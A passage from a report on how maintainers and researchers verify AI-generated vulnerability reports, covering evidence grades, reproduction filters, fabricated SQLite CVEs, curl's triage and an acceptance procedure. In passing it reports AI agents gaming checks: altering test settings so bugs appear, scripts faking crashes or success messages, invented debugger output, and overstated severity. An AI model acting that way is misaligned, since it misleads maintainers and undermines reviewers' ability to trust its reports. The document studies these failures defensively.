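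A check can exist in the code and still enforce the wrong rule. In the invented function delete_document, software could verify the team comparison, because both values come from the right places, but this would not show that the rule should be about ownership. FLINT prompts the model to decide whether the permission is the one the operation requires, so the answer is again a judgement about intent. A record for access-control flaws should therefore include the purpose and its source, as in the earlier template, alongside the check that is supposed to enforce that purpose.

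### What logic flaws would need

Other logic flaws involve a sequence of steps the designers never meant to allow. *Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning* (Fang, Liu and Xing, 2026) describes a system that looks for these flaws in smart-home and other connected devices. The system needs a written description of how the device, its user and the online service interact, a security goal, and a threat model that sets out what an attacker can do. A language model translates these into formal rules. A program called a model checker then explores the states those rules allow and reports any sequence of events that breaks the goal.

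The system found 35 flaws in 27 devices. Thirty of the flaws were previously unknown, and Fang and colleagues carried out attacks on real devices for all 30. But the system analyses the design rather than the code, so it would miss a flaw that a programmer introduced while implementing a sound design. *LogicScan* (Liu, 2026) takes a related approach to smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often handle money. It expresses the business rules behind different contracts in a common language and looks for rules that a contract fails to enforce.

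These systems can apply a rule more consistently than a model reading prose, but a person or a model still has to supply the right rule. If the security goal is only that strangers must not control a device, the model checker will not report that a former owner still can.

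## Requiring evidence from running the code

Checks such as VERA's compare a model's explanation with the source code, but they never run the program. Running it produces evidence that doesn't depend on how a model describes the code and is usually easier to repeat. A model's own judgement can vary from run to run. In *The History Is the Detector* (2026), an agent checked the same candidate flaws in Pillow, a Python image library, ten times. Each run produced between 125 and 147 findings, but together the runs produced 243 different ones, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 in just one. A saved test would normally give the same result all ten times, unless the flaw depends on timing.

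### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

In the function evict_entry, line 11 frees a cache entry and line 13 then reads the entry's name. A reviewer could collect six kinds of evidence for this flaw, including evidence from a sanitizer, a tool that developers build into a program to detect errors, such as reads of freed memory, while the program runs.

| Evidence | Example for evict_entry | What it supports | What it leaves open |
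|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted line | `audit_log(e->name)` on line 13 | The line exists | Whether it does any harm |
| Traced path | Lines 9 to 13, when `refs` reaches zero | The fault is possible if each step is right | Whether the program can follow this path |
| Failing test | A test that evicts an entry with one reference | The code does not do what the test expects | Whether the expectation is right, and why the test failed |
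| Sanitizer report | A read of freed memory on line 13 | This memory error happened in this run | Whether an outsider can cause it, and where the mistake began |
| Reproduced proof of concept | An outside input that causes the same error in the whole program | An outsider can trigger the fault in the tested setup | The root cause, the severity, and whether real installations use that setup |
| Patch that stops it | Line 13 moved above the test of `refs` | The changed code plays a part in the fault | Whether other inputs still trigger it, and whether the patch breaks something |

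Running the patched code tests the explanation of the flaw as well as the flaw itself. If a developer moved line 8, as the mistaken explanation in VERA's example suggests, the sanitizer would still report an error at line 13.

This order suits memory errors best. Sanitizers don't detect missing permission checks, so for an access-control flaw, a failing test may be the strongest evidence available before someone writes a patch.

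### Agentic Interpretation

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, built similar distinctions into the harness, which is the software that surrounds a model and runs its tools. The model proposes entries for a certificate, a written record of its evidence. The harness decides whether to accept each entry and gives each part of the certificate one of four grades:

- **Open:** there is no evidence yet.
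- **Filled:** the model has written something but has not cited any code.
- **Cited:** the entry names a file and line that exist.
- **Witnessed:** the harness ran the code and observed the event itself.

A model can't grade its own evidence, so if it writes that it reproduced a crash, the entry counts as "cited" at most. The harness also rejects a final answer that contradicts the certificate or lacks the required evidence. These rules are deterministic, so another person can recheck the certificate later without the model.

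The main test that involved running code used warnings from static analysis tools, which had flagged possible null-pointer errors and resource leaks in 30 Java projects. For each warning, an agent using the open model GLM-5 wrote small programs meant to trigger the fault, and the harness ran them in isolation. He and colleagues specified in advance what would count as a witness to the fault. For a crash, the flagged line had to be the last line of the project's own code to run before the error. For a leak, a file opened at the flagged line had to still be open when the program finished. After 12 failed attempts, or when its budget ran out, the agent could report only that it had found no witness, not that the warning was false.

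The agent produced witnesses for 293 of 475 null-pointer warnings (61.7%) and 62 of 117 leak warnings (53.0%). A comparison agent with the same model and tests, but an ordinary command line instead of a certificate, produced witnesses for 253 and 58. The difference for leaks is too small to mean much, and each agent ran only once. The certificate more clearly reduced cost, from $8.83 to $3.66 per warning. Both agents' positive findings were equally well supported, because the support came from the declared tests.

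Those warnings had no known correct answers to check against, so He and colleagues also used 142 pairs of faulty and repaired programs from the Juliet suite. The harness confirmed a fault in every faulty program and in none of the repaired ones. The agent tried to break 138 of the repaired programs, and the harness rejected every attempt. However, the researchers wrote two fake error reports by hand that the crash test would have accepted. The perfect score therefore depends partly on the fact that no agent tried to fake a report.

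Agentic Interpretation also helped on tasks where the agent could only read code. When GLM-5 predicted whether a patch would fail its tests, its F1 for spotting bad patches rose from 0.256 to 0.543. Ugare and Chandra's reasoning template, which has no such gate, reached only 0.268. With the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose from 0.598 to 0.654, but He and colleagues do not claim this difference as an effect. When GLM-5 had to find faulty lines, its top guess covered the whole fault in 40% of cases, up from 14%. Evidence in these tasks could only reach the "cited" grade, and the harness did not check whether the cited code supported the claim.

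He and colleagues compare their design with proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s in which a program's supplier includes a formal proof that the program obeys a safety rule. The recipient checks the proof with a small, trusted program, so they don't have to trust the supplier. Agentic Interpretation treats the model as the untrusted supplier and the harness as the checker, but its guarantee is much narrower. A valid proof covers every run of the program, while a witness covers a single run and can only show that a fault is present. The witness doesn't show that an ordinary user could reach the fault.

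### How review teams reproduce findings

A dashboard from Anthropic (2026) has the largest published count. It tracks flaws that Claude models found in open-source software. Six outside security firms reproduce the issues they receive, judge whether each is real, and write reports for the maintainers. By 2 November 2026, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

This is strong evidence that most of the reviewed findings were real, but it doesn't establish the same rate for all 37,966 candidates. The firms had reviewed only about 17% of them, and Anthropic prioritises those that look most serious. The confirmed findings also include bugs that someone had already reported, and real bugs that maintainers may never fix because the code is hard to reach. Of the 5,087 findings that maintainers had received, Anthropic had sent 3,225 (63%) directly, without the independent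 check. Some maintainers had asked to receive them this way.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a system in which an agent looks for a bug in one part of the browser and has to create a test case that triggers it. The system discards suspected bugs that it can't reproduce. Mozilla fixed 271 bugs found with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in Firefox 150 alone.

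Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead says in Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* that there were fewer than 15 false alarms. They made up at most about 5% of what passed the filter. Most occurred because the agent had changed a condition to make the bug appear, for example by switching on a setting meant for testing. Grinstead says the filter is reliable if success is clearly defined, which is easiest for memory errors. Neither account gives the number of suspicions that the system dismissed, so readers can't calculate what share survived or how many of the dismissed ones were real flaws.

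Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, uses reproduction as one of several checks. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the agents that look for flaws can compile and run test code. Another agent, with a different prompt, then tries to disprove each finding. For flaws in shared libraries, further agents check whether an attacker's input can reach the faulty code from outside. Cloudflare found that models did better when asked separately whether code was faulty and whether an attacker could reach it. *Project Glasswing* doesn't report what share of findings survived either.

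OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes testing findings in isolation "where possible", so some reported findings may not have been reproduced. False positives fell by more than half during the trial period, but the starting rate isn't given, so readers can't tell how many remained. In Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, the company's experts judged that only a fraction of the raw findings were true exposures after considering whether attackers could reach and exploit them and whether existing defences already helped.

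*Agent Smith in Action* (2026), which examines tools that AI agents use, follows a stricter procedure. For each suspected flaw, a model proposes a test and predicts an effect that a person could observe, such as a new file. An analyst sets up the software on an isolated machine and runs the test. The finding counts as confirmed only if the predicted effect occurs. This also gives some evidence about the explanation, since a crash for an unrelated reason would not match the prediction.

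### When the crash is real but the explanation is wrong

Lu and colleagues argue that a proof of concept cannot be valid if it is built on a misidentified root cause. This claim is too strong, because an input can crash a program even if nobody understands why.

Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, describes a script that was supposed to reproduce CVE-2020-1967, a flaw in how OpenSSL handles a malformed part of a connection request. The script crashed OpenSSL, as expected, but it did so by calling one of OpenSSL's functions directly with a null pointer, which also crashed the version in which the developers had fixed the flaw. A comment in the script described it as simulating the vulnerability.

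The script came from a collection of 102 cases that an earlier research team had published with a system for reproducing known flaws. Chen ran all of them and applied two further tests to many of those that produced a sign of a flaw:

- **The patched version.** A genuine sign should disappear once the flaw is gone. In 20 of 30 cases, it was still there.
- **Harmless input.** A genuine sign should not appear without the attack. In 7 of the 16 cases that gave a usable result, it did.

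The figure of 20 of 30 may overstate the problem, because some of the "patched" systems had no fix available and were probably still vulnerable. All the cases also came from one collection. Still, the failures show why a success message is poor evidence by itself. One script, for example, printed its message without checking whether the attack had worked.

An accurate sanitizer report can also lead a developer to the wrong part of the code. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler should pack a function call's arguments into a list when there are 15 or more, but it sometimes failed to because of an incorrect limit. Another part of mruby then treated a single value as a list and read outside the permitted memory. The sanitizer reported this second part, where the crash happened, although the mistake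 was in the compiler.

An AI agent added a check where the program crashed, and the proof of concept stopped working. But similar array operations could still cause the same error. In other cases, the program no longer crashed but silently used the wrong arguments. Someone who tested only the original input would have accepted both the patch and the mistaken explanation behind it.

To measure how common this is, Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents on 213 flaws whose proper fix lay outside the functions named in the crash report. The top three agents stopped the original proof of concept in over 97% of tasks. Their success rate fell to 75–82% when the researchers tried more crashing inputs, and to about half when the patched program also had to behave correctly on harmless inputs and pass the project's tests. The researchers chose flaws that make this mistake likely, so the drop would probably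 be smaller for an ordinary mix of flaws.

*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) warns that a patch can pass every test in even a larger set of saved inputs while the flaw remains reachable by another path. *P2Patch* (2026) therefore has an agent attack the patched program again, and each successful bypass becomes a test that the next patch must pass. Reviewers also need to check that the program still works. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026) separately counts whether a patch stops the proof of concept and whether it passes the developers' tests, because a patch can do either without the other.

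Reproducing a flaw doesn't show how severe it is either. In Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), reviewers examined 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. Almost a third of the real flaws were less severe than the model had rated them.

Mozilla usually doesn't build an attack to judge a bug's severity. It rates certain memory errors as high severity from the sanitizer report alone, on the cautious assumption that a determined attacker could exploit them. This saves time and reduces the risk of dismissing a dangerous bug, but the rating doesn't show that the bug is exploitable. In earlier work with Mozilla, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn the bugs it had found into working attacks (*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*).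 It succeeded in two cases after several hundred attempts, and only with some of the browser's protections removed. Newer models are better at this, so a failed attempt by an older one is weak evidence that a bug is harmless.

### When a real flaw can't be reproduced

When an attempt to reproduce a flaw fails, the cause is often too little effort or a problem with the setup. *NICE* (2026) limited the time and money its system spent reproducing each known flaw, and acknowledges that more attempts might have succeeded. Its data also contained no flaws in operating-system kernels. The test can also be wrong. In one of Chen's cases, the attack worked, but the script reported that nothing had happened because it was looking for a file that the attack never created.

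Three kinds of flaw are especially hard to reproduce:

- **Configuration flaws** appear only with particular settings or connected services, which a tester has to recreate.
- **Race conditions** depend on the order in which two operations happen to finish. A test may pass many times before the harmful order occurs. Mozilla's agents did reproduce some of these, in one case by making the risky moment last longer, so they are not beyond the reach of current models.
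- **Design flaws** may produce no error at all. One Firefox report concerned an image that a less trusted part of the browser could pass to a more trusted part for decoding. This would become dangerous only in combination with a separate flaw in the decoder, so there was no crash to demonstrate.

The invented function delete_document also fails without an error. A tester could log in as a team member who doesn't own the document, try to delete it, and expect a refusal. But that expectation has to come from the comment or from someone who knows the product, because a test based on the code alone would pass.

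*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) describes a sensible way to report such cases. Its system runs a proof of concept if it can. Otherwise, it lists the conditions it could not confirm and keeps its conclusion cautious.

### What a reproduction filter gains and loses

The following calculation is only an illustration, and all its inputs are assumptions. Suppose a model produces 1,000 candidate findings and a team keeps only those it can reproduce. Let p be the share of candidates that are real flaws, r the share of real flaws that the team reproduces, and f the share of false findings that pass the test by mistake. The precision after the filter is

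pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

If p is 30%, r is 60% and f is 2%, the filter keeps 180 of the 300 real flaws and 14 of the 700 false findings. Reviewers read 194 reports instead of 1,000, and precision rises from 30% to 93%. But the filter also rejects 120 real flaws, which make up about 15% of the 806 rejected findings. Rejection therefore only halves the probability that a finding is real, which is far from proof that the code is safe.

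The next table keeps r at 60% and changes the other two assumptions.

| Real flaws among the 1,000 | False findings that pass | Findings kept | Precision | Real flaws lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2% | 194 | 93% | 120 |
| 300 | 20% | 320 | 56% | 120 |
| 100 | 2% | 78 | 77% | 40 |
| 100 | 20% | 240 | 25% | 40 |

A loose test hurts precision most when real flaws are rare. With 100 real flaws, raising f from 2% to 20% cuts precision from 77% to 25%. Testing the patched version and a harmless input, as Chen did, can keep f low.

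The filter may also remove some kinds of real flaws more than others. Suppose 200 of the 300 real flaws are memory errors, of which the team reproduces 80%, and the other 100 are permission and design flaws, of which it reproduces 20%. The team still keeps 180 real flaws, but only 20 of them are permission and design flaws, so their share falls from a third to a ninth. A team that looked only at reproduced findings could wrongly conclude that its software has few permission problems.

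## Deciding what to do with a report

Whether or not a team has reproduced a finding, someone still has to decide whether it is a security flaw, how serious it is and what to change. In open-source projects, the maintainers, who are often volunteers, make these decisions. The curl project, which makes a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, has described this work in unusual detail.

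### From invented flaws to real bugs

During 2025 and early 2026, curl received many reports of flaws that did not exist. Its long-time maintainer examines one of them in an October talk (Daniel Stenberg, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, 2026). The report named a function that curl does not contain and described a crash that does not happen. It also included output from gdb, a tool for inspecting a running program, but the session was made up, including the processor's register values. A pasted record of a run is therefore no more reliable than any other claim until someone repeats the run.

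At the time, curl paid for valid reports through a bug bounty. It ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 and left HackerOne, which handled the reports, but returned to it in March. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April, invented reports were no longer a problem. Reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, and the team confirmed 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024.

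Ending payments may have discouraged people from submitting whatever a model wrote. But maintainers of more than 25 other projects told Stenberg they saw the same trend, so better models probably explain much of the change. Invented reports still arrive occasionally. In August 2026, the team banned a reporter whose AI had apparently misled him, according to Stenberg's weekly email of 14 August.

The number of reports has become the harder problem. The curl project received three or four a week in September 2025 (Stenberg, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, 2025) and about ten a day for several days in October 2026 (Stenberg's email of 24 October 2026). Each report takes hours or days to assess, and good reports take longer than bad ones because the team can't quickly dismiss them. The maintainers stopped accepting reports for all of July to recover.

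### Real bugs that are not vulnerabilities

Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the reports to curl described an ordinary bug, a real defect with no security consequence. Adding the 15–16% that were vulnerabilities suggests that nearly six in ten reports pointed to a real problem, though the two figures may cover slightly different periods.

A batch from Anthropic shows how far apart "real" and "vulnerable" can be. Curl had joined OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic scans important open-source projects, and on 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Most came with a test to reproduce the problem, and many with a suggested patch. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

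| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The precision of this batch is 91% (41/45) if any defect counts as correct, but 11% (5/45) if only vulnerabilities do. Published confirmation rates are hard to compare because they depend on which of these is counted. The outside firms that checked Anthropic's findings in other projects confirmed 94.2% as real, but the maintainers of those projects might not agree that all of those findings were security flaws.

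The finding that was completely wrong described curl's correct code as vulnerable. A maintainer who trusted the explanation and applied the recommended patch would have introduced the vulnerability that the finding described.

Part of the gap between 91% and 11% arises because curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Stenberg's reason for the change is that models now try strange combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens. Some of these combinations are unlikely to occur in practice. Others fail every time, so a programmer who used one would notice at once. He argues that issuing a CVE for such a bug protects no users and creates work for everyone who has to respond to it.

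The argument is reasonable, but it comes from people who are overloaded and would benefit from rejecting more reports. They also can't know how every user runs curl, so a combination that looks absurd to them could be part of someone's product. Outsiders can now see and challenge most of these decisions, which is one safeguard. Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, as Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). A maintainer labels each new report "assess" and later changes the label to "none", "low" or "medium". Anyone may comment, and the team will reconsider a decision if someone makes a convincing case.

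Reports of high or critical severity stay private until there is a fix, because publishing them early would help attackers. Publishing lesser flaws early also helps attackers to some extent, and Stenberg accepts that they will have slightly longer to exploit those flaws. He thinks a serious flaw is unlikely to be made public by mistake, because reporters almost never understate a problem.

### A serious flaw from report to fix

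OSS Scanner had also found one of curl's worst flaws in years. Luna Tong of Anthropic reported it on 15 September 2026, and the curl team confirmed it within hours. The flaw, CVE-2026-92392, is a use-after-free in uploads over HTTP/2, a protocol that can carry several transfers over one connection. As Stenberg explains on his blog, an attack would work roughly like this:

1. A program uses curl to upload data to a malicious server.
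2. The server pauses the upload, sends part of a reply and cancels the transfer, but keeps the connection open.
3. Curl ends the transfer but leaves behind a pointer to the transfer's "handle", the block of memory that describes it.
4. The program frees the handle and then shuts down the connection. During the shutdown, curl downloads more data from the server, and this data can land in the memory that the handle used to occupy.
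5. Curl follows the old pointer and runs whatever code the server's data tells it to.

Each step describes an event that a maintainer can look for in the code or in a run. The report also came with a complete software environment for reproducing the attack. Stenberg calls both the report and the reproduction "awesome".

The team needed different information to assess the severity. The attack succeeds only if the upload is about 135 KB, the attacker knows what kind of processor the victim uses, and the program allocates memory in a particular order, which varies between systems. A crash is the most likely result. The team therefore rated the flaw high but not critical, and shortened its release cycle from eight weeks to six. The fix came out on 14 October, 29 days after the report.

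### How invented flaws received CVE numbers

Curl is an official CVE numbering authority for its own code, so it can refuse to give an invented flaw a number. In July 2026, someone obtained CVE numbers by another route for dozens of supposed flaws, many of them in SQLite, a widely used database. Afek Berger of the security company JFrog reports in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (2026) that 54 of the 55 advisories from one GitHub repository were complete fabrications. The other described a real bug but had unverified CVE details.

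The repository was new, and its advisories passed through several organisations:

1. **MITRE**, the organisation that runs the CVE list, accepts submissions through a public form. Berger writes that it doesn't properly verify who is submitting, and that the submitter can propose a severity score.
2. **The National Vulnerability Database (NVD)**, run by the US standards agency NIST, used to have experts check each entry. It largely stopped doing so in February 2024, when the number of reports became too large.
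3. **CISA**, the US cybersecurity agency, adds information to entries to help fill this gap. In this case, it agreed with the critical ratings.
4. **Other databases and security scanners** copy the entries, so a company's software may automatically open an urgent ticket.

None of these steps requires a proof of concept. CVE-2026-51302 describes a flaw that doesn't exist, yet it received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 in the NVD. The software company Red Hat first gave it 10, then lowered the score to 7.6, which is still high.

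Berger examined six of the SQLite cases in detail. One advisory cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that has only 2,706 lines in the version it named. Another described a fix in SQLite 3.51.3, but the file in question had not changed since the previous release. He also compiled the relevant versions and ran each advisory's proof of concept with a sanitizer. Some inputs ran normally and others failed as invalid, but none caused a memory error.

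A reviewer who looked at the wrong version of SQLite could have missed the problem with CVE-2026-51302. The advisory attributed the bug to a function called exprComputeOperands, which exists in newer versions but not in 3.41.0, the version it named. The supposed cause was also impossible, because the function that the advisory described as freeing memory only puts a number back on a list for reuse.

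Berger also ran the advisories through an AI-text detector, which flagged them. That result is much weaker evidence, because every report curl has received in recent months involved AI to some extent, and most were accurate. A better test is whether the cited code exists and does what the report describes.

MITRE seems to have rejected the whole batch on the day JFrog published its findings, according to Alan Coopersmith's *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* (2026). Before that, a user had complained on the SQLite user forum (2026) that MITRE accepts a CVE from anyone without validation but requires validation to remove one, and had advised readers to assume that new SQLite CVEs were fake. That advice is understandable, but it could lead someone to ignore a real flaw.

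### Filtering reports before maintainers see them

Finding possible flaws now costs far less than checking them. In his talk, Stenberg quotes an estimate from the company Contrast Security about a scan of 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000.

GitHub and Microsoft took on some of this work in a pilot called Codename MDASH. They reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, 2026). Each project received about 16 reports on average, a much more manageable number. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 5% of the findings reached the projects, but these figures don't show how many of the discarded findings were real.

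In October 2026, Google paused submissions of product vulnerabilities to its bounty programme for open-source software, which had paid up to $31,337 for a flaw. According to Garland (*Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, 2026), Google considers the vast majority of automated submissions invalid and plans to give an update in early 2027. Its other bounty programmes remain open. In March, Google had warned of a surge in AI-generated reports, some about hallucinated bugs and others about low-impact issues (Keverenge, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, 2026).

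This seems to conflict with Stenberg's account of accurate reports, but he and Google may be judging different things. Curl confirms only about 15% of its reports as vulnerabilities, so most would also be "invalid" in a programme that pays only for vulnerabilities. Google was also still offering money, which may attract people who don't check a model's output.

### How people use a model's answer

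A wrong explanation does the most harm when the reader acts on it. Biolo, Tezza and colleagues have designed an experiment to measure whether a model's help leads developers to write "fake fixes", which pass the ordinary tests of what a program should do but leave the security flaw in place (*Helpful or Harmful?*, 2026). Replacing sprintf in get_conn_text could be such a fix.

Biolo and colleagues plan to recruit 60 freelance developers. After two practice tasks, each developer will repair four vulnerable Python programs, two by hand and two with a model, with 30 minutes per program. Half the group will use the model on one pair of programs and half on the other, so that differences in skill or difficulty don't distort the comparison. Developers can see one set of tests while they work. A second set, whose results they never see, tries other ways of exploiting the same flaw.

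So far, Biolo and colleagues have reported only a pilot, in which eight PhD students worked with GPT-4o mini and a 20-minute limit.

| | By hand | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 16 | 16 |
| Average time | 15.6 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Ran out of time | 5 | 7 |
| Passed the functional tests | 9 | 8 |
| Also passed all the security tests | 7 | 8 |
| Fake fixes | 2 | 0 |

Both fake fixes came from people working by hand, the opposite of what the researchers expected. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be chance. The time saving is also uncertain, because more attempts hit the 20-minute limit with the model than by hand, and these counted as 20 minutes however long the repair would have taken.

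More worryingly, the students' comments show that they knew little about the flaws or the database systems involved and trusted the model's output with little checking. Some noticed that changing a single line could make the visible tests pass, and were unsure whether their patches were correct.

Biolo and colleagues review earlier studies with differing results. In Perry and colleagues' experiment with 47 participants, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. Sandoval and colleagues found only marginal differences in a study of 58 participants. In a study of 25 people by Asare and colleagues, an assistant improved security on the harder of two problems. These studies used older models, and their participants wrote new code instead of judging reports.

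Serafini and colleagues manipulated ChatGPT to recommend MD5, an insecure method, to 76 participants. Neither warnings nor changes to the prompts overcame the participants' over-reliance on the advice. This suggests that a note such as "AI can make mistakes" is a poor defence against a false explanation, and that reviewers need a check that works even when they don't suspect a mistake.

None of these results isolates the effect of the explanation, because the assistants also supplied code. A direct test would give all reviewers the same code and verdict, but vary whether the explanation was correct, wrong or missing. It would then measure how often they found the root cause and whether their patches removed the flaw.

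### An acceptance procedure

The suggested procedure below is based on these experiences and on errors measured in studies. It starts with the fields a report must contain. In a guide for reporters, Stenberg asks for a short summary, the version, a proof of concept and, if possible, a patch. The other fields deal with common errors in models' explanations.

| Field | What it should contain |
|---|---|
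| Summary | A few sentences by a person on what goes wrong and what harm it does |
| Version | The exact version tested and, if known, the earliest one affected |
| Root cause | The file, function and line, and the condition that triggers the flaw |
| Broken rule | What the code should do, and the source for this, such as the documentation |
| Attack | What the attacker controls, which settings they need and what they gain |
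| Proof of concept | A script that the team can run, with the expected result |
| Unknowns | Anything the reporter assumed or could not test |
| Proposals | A suggested patch and severity, if the reporter has them |

Stenberg wants a person to write the summary because someone who can't explain the flaw in a few sentences probably doesn't understand it. The summary also saves the team from starting with hundreds of lines of repetitive text. But a reporter could have a model write the summary too, so their answers to follow-up questions may be a better test of understanding.

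The team should do the cheapest checks first:

1. **Look up the cited code in the stated version.** This takes minutes and would have exposed several of the invented SQLite flaws.
2. **Search the documentation and earlier reports.** Many reports to curl describe behaviour that the documentation already explains, and several people often find the same flaw with similar tools.
3. **Run the proof of concept on an isolated machine.** Run it again with harmless input for comparison.
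4. **Compare the explanation with the code.** Start with the claim that the verdict depends on most, such as a missing check, and look for anything that refutes it.
5. **Write the fix and test it.** Use the original input, other inputs that exploit the same cause, and the project's own tests.

This order can save a lot of time. Suppose the first two checks take five minutes per finding and eliminate half of Contrast Security's 3,560 findings, and the rest need another 30 minutes each. The review would then take about 1,190 hours, instead of 1,780 hours if every finding took 30 minutes. The five minutes and the half are assumptions, so a team should measure how long its own checks take and how many findings they eliminate.

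The checks lead to different decisions:

| What the team finds | What to do |
|---|---|
| The cited code isn't in the stated version, and the proof of concept shows nothing | Reject the report |
| The behaviour is documented and intended | Reject the report |
| The defect is real, but an attacker gains nothing from it | Treat it as an ordinary bug |
| The flaw is real, but the explanation names the wrong cause | Accept the flaw and correct the explanation before anyone writes a patch |
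| The code matches the description, but the proof of concept fails or is missing | Ask the reporter for the missing detail |
| Nobody has stated the rule that the code supposedly breaks | Ask whoever is responsible for the product |

A rejection should include the reason, as curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* requires. A reporter who made an honest mistake about the version can then correct it. A failed proof of concept alone is not enough reason to reject a report, since the setup may have caused the failure.

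A request for more information should name the missing fact. "Which caller passes a null pointer here?" is more useful than "Please provide more evidence", which a reporter can answer with another page of plausible text from a model. If the reporter can't answer and the team can't settle the question itself, the team can close the report and offer to reopen it if new evidence arrives.

The product's owner has to say who may delete a document using the hypothetical function `delete_document`, ideally before an engineer spends a day on a patch.

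The maintainers should decide the severity after discussing it with the reporter. A score from a model or a public database is only a proposal. Curl's maintainers reduced the one medium rating in Anthropic's batch to low, and the invented SQLite flaws had scores of 7.5 to 9.8. Whoever decides should write down the conditions an attack needs, as Stenberg did for the HTTP/2 flaw, so others can challenge the rating.

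Stenberg notes in *a CVE dispute* (2026) that curl's maintainers rate flaws from their own point of view because they don't know how people use the software. Each organisation that uses curl therefore has to judge its own risk. A company that uploads files to servers chosen by its customers should have installed the HTTP/2 fix immediately, while one that only downloads files from its own server could have waited for its next routine update.
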